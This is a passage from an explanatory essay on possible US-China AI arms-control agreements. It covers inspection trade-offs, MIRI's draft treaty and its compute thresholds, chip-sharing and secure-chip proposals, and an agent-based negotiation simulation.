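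Instead of chips, the leader could offer access to its models or a share of the wealth they create. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions both, and suggests that the models might be one generation old. Access to old models would not interest China much today. Its best models trail the American ones by about seven months, so a year-old American model might be no better than its own. Old models would be attractive only if the leader were much further ahead.

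Money helps the follower in the race less directly than chips do, although a government could spend it on chip factories. But the two sides would have to agree on how much of a country's growth came from AI, and the leader could stop paying. Congress would probably refuse to send China a share of American profits, so the United States would more likely share the gains through lower tariffs or guaranteed access to American AI services.

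### Enough inspection, but not too much

All these terms depend on each side being able to check the other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that the access a state needs to verify its rival's compliance can also reveal where the rival is weak or how to attack it.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. If one ignores the fact that states value later gains less than immediate ones, the first state has no reason to cheat when

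[p + d(1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the monitor detects one that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for complying, which the monitor withdraws if it finds out about the build-up. G is the gain from success, and c is the cost of trying. The expression in square brackets is the total chance that the monitor finds out, because in this model it always learns of a successful build-up.

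Suppose R is 0.3, G is 0.9 and c is 0.02. If secret build-ups succeed 20% of the time, the monitor must detect at least 42% of the failed ones to deter cheating. If better technology raises the success rate to 30%, the monitor must detect at least 76% of the failed ones.

There is also an upper limit on how much access a deal can allow, because a monitor that learned enough would do better to attack or out-arm its rival than to keep the agreement. If that happened once access was good enough to detect 60% of unfinished build-ups, a deal could work when p was 20% but not when it was 30%. Coe and Vaynman find that without an upper limit, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could keep opening up until its rival was satisfied. Distrust alone therefore does not explain why states fail to agree.

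The naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspectors, because spies and reporters could easily find a half-built battleship. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain objected partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Inspections would have revealed that Britain could not keep its promise to defend France.

Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Similarly, if China refused to let inspectors into a data centre, the refusal alone would not show that it was breaking an AI agreement.

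Being ahead or behind changes what a state wants to hide. A follower may not want the leader to know how few chips it has, or where they are, in case the leader sabotages them. A register of serial numbers would also expose China's smuggled Nvidia chips and perhaps the people who supplied them. The leader has more to fear from inspectors learning how its laboratories train their models, because the follower could copy the methods. It also has more data centres to open to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman expect a given inspection to be riskier for a closed state than for an open one, which has fewer secrets left to reveal, so China might face more risk from inspections than the leader even if they covered fewer of its sites.

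Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where the 1964 freeze negotiations had failed because better spy satellites let each side count the other's missiles without sending inspectors. If they are right, the Soviet Union's improved position was not the only reason it signed in 1972. But better satellites do not explain why, in the early 1980s, each government took up the other's old arguments about a freeze, so position probably still mattered.

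Analysts disagree about how hard it will be to verify an AI agreement. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that, with substantial preparation, governments could reduce the difficulty to a level they managed in nuclear arms control. They would need an affordable way to check chips without exposing private information, and a basic inspection system that they could quickly expand. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general but has better prospects for superintelligence. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would gain little by building one in secret, so weaker inspections might be enough to deter it, but only if both governments believe they would lose control.

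Better technology will not necessarily solve the problem, because tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021). Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how this could become a cycle. A state that fears what AI could infer from its records will hand over fewer of them. Its rival is then less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home demand more intrusive checks, which increases the state's original fear.

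Daley's main remedy is to design inspections that show only whether a state is complying, and to let that state check what the inspectors collected and kept. The INF Treaty is an encouraging precedent. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own weapons plants. They later devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could check an AI data centre in this way if the state were determined to cheat.

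Daley also considers a bargain weaker than any of the four limits on compute. The United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but both could train models as large as they liked. A follower would welcome the warning. A leader might also agree if it expected its lead to be temporary and wanted to avoid a sudden emergency response from its rival. But a leader that expected to win a lasting monopoly would have little reason to reveal how close it was to getting one.

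### An equal ban for unequal states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the size of training runs and locate most of the world's AI chips.

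The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that go into a model. It sets these thresholds:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring, using only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

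These limits are low. DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025. A group of 16 H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Each country would therefore have 120 days to move every larger group of chips into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Each country would also send the treaty's technical body a register of these chips, updated every 90 days.

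An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to consent in writing to any training run that needed approval. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director-general could change the training thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

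This arrangement gives the follower an equal say despite its smaller stock of chips. The ban also removes most of the leader's advantage in training new models. China has the equivalent of about two million H100s, which in theory could perform 10²⁴ operations in under nine minutes. The United States could do it faster, but the ban would stop both countries from training a larger model. The United States would keep its advantage in running existing models, which the draft still allows. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead under the agreement.

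A limit on training compute becomes weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a follower with 20 units of compute could do in about 18 months what the leader does with 100 today. The draft therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services to monitor several thousand researchers, or perhaps tens of thousands. This ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a researcher can develop an idea without a large data centre.

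Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. This threat is more believable against a small country than against China or the United States. If either of those two cheated, the other could not count on the Executive Council to punish it, because the council needs the consent of both. The country that was cheated would have to act alone or with other members.

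The draft has no expiry date. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years showing that they could solve safety problems and there was agreement on how to control misuse. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades. A follower that hoped to catch up would find such a long halt hard to accept, but its veto would at least prevent the leader from raising the limits when that suited only the leader.

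The draft seems acceptable to both sides only if both believe racing is extremely dangerous. Scher and colleagues recognised in 2025 that neither government was worried enough, and proposed starting with smaller steps to build confidence. Their plan has also become harder to carry out. They want to halt training before anyone builds a system whose use could cause a catastrophe, because governments would otherwise have to control its use as well. Anthropic has since trained Mythos Preview, which it considered too risky for general release. A similar treaty negotiated now would probably need rules for running models as well as training them.

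### When monitoring falls mostly on the leader

Scher and Thiergart describe a very different agreement in one of their hypothetical futures. An American company, working with the US government, builds an AI system that can do almost all the work people now do remotely. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China fears it will use the system to develop superintelligence. China threatens war unless American development slows.

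Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario, set in early 2026, in which the United States and China agree to let China check that American AI is advancing slowly. Both governments want to avoid a war that might become nuclear. Most of the monitoring applies to the United States because China has so little compute. China might also receive older models or a share of American economic growth. Scher and Thiergart present the scenario as plausible, but not as their main prediction, and no such agreement followed.

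As with sabotage in the bargaining model, the threat of war gets the follower better terms than its share of compute would suggest. The agreement also puts most of the burden of inspection on the leader, which has the most valuable methods to protect. The leader would accept that only if it feared war more than revealing methods that would help its rival catch up.

A practical objection is that a country with a small share of the world's chips can still have enough to be dangerous. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A state could hide a site of that size and link it to others for one large training run. China's two million H100-equivalents would fill 400 such sites. In their later draft treaty, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.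 The United States would therefore have good reason to insist on inspecting China too.

Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would make inspections less intrusive for both countries. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still run a model for users, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train one efficiently across many groups. Inspectors would have to visit the data centre to check the cables and equipment, but they would not need to see any code, which would help protect both the leader's techniques and the follower's secrets. The method suits a country that wants to keep using AI while it pauses training.

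### Chips for states that accept the rules

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would leave the leader in a much stronger position. It would reserve advanced chips for states certified by an international AI agency, which would set safety standards and monitor whether each state enforced them. The agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries restrict exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept international safeguards.

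The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Chipmakers and large buyers report each transfer of an advanced chip to a registry. Belfield thinks six companies could provide enough reports to begin.
2. Each company in the supply chain becomes responsible for the chips it holds, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips include security features. Some would confirm a chip's location, limit its links to other chips or stop it working without regular permission.
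4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not meet the agency's standards.

This agreement would set a condition for buying chips without capping how many a country may have. The United States could keep its advantage of 100 units to 20 and continue to grow, provided it regulated its own companies. That makes the agreement easier for the leader to accept than a ratio or a ceiling. It would also give China a way to obtain chips that current controls deny it. Belfield argues that the penalty for leaving would last, because advanced chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile.

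China would have several reasons to refuse. The agreement would slow the leader only as much as the safety standards did, and countries allied with the United States would control the supply. The permission feature would let those countries switch off Chinese data centres, a more serious version of the tampering that Chinese officials already fear. Belfield acknowledges that critics might see the arrangement as an unfair hierarchy, and that it would encourage smuggling and efforts to build a separate supply chain. He thinks an agency without China is more likely because of the rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage.

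Under one of Belfield's optional features, chips would need approval from several parties before starting a very large training run. This could make the bargain more equal if American data centres used the same system and China held one of the approvals, because the follower could then veto the leader's largest training runs. The United States would have to give up much more under such a deal, and Belfield does not propose that China should have this power.

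### Bargaining between simulated governments

Researchers have also used AI agents to look for terms that rivals might accept. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulated 13 actors affected by the American chip controls of 2022, including the US and Chinese governments, Taiwan, the European Union, and American and Chinese chip companies and AI laboratories. Each agent received a record of what its real counterpart had said and done.

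Argument alone rarely changed the agents' positions. In ten rounds of persuasion, agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 changed position once in 370 opportunities, and those running on Qwen2.5-72B did so 13 times in 390. The agents could then propose joint projects, which the others could accept, change or reject. Over six rounds they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. They split into two rival blocs, one around secure Western supply chains and the other around Chinese self-reliance.

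When the researchers required each agent to include a rival as a partner, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both the United States and China. The agents proposed allowing trade in weaker chips that both sides could verify, and exempting older chipmaking technology from the controls. Other deals exchanged compute for safety commitments, or market access for an end to retaliation. None of the deals included trade in the most advanced chips.

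These terms are useful as a list of ideas. Several resemble what the two governments have already tried, but neither has publicly offered an exchange of compute for safety. A negotiator could use such a simulation to find a combination of concessions that people had overlooked, or to see which companies and allies might object to it.

The counts are almost no evidence of how likely a real agreement is. Le and colleagues state that the instruction to include a rival caused the difference between none and 37. A coalition could also consist of companies, whose cooperation would not commit either government to anything. The agents' records came from public sources, which show much less of what governments say in private than of what they say in public. Both models were trained on text written after 2022, so their output may repeat published accounts of the dispute rather than reflect reasoning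 about what each side would accept.

Le and colleagues tested how well their system predicted whether laws would pass, which actors they would affect, and whether they would help or harm those actors. They did not score the terms of the imagined deals against real negotiations. Their results also varied between runs. In the smallest test, a fifth of the predictions changed when the same models received identical requests.

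The simulation kept the same leader and follower throughout, so it cannot show how position affects bargaining. Researchers could rerun it with China ahead in chips, or with the gap closing instead of widening, and compare the terms. That would show whether the agents respond to the balance of power or repeat each country's usual positions, though it would still be evidence about the models, not the governments.
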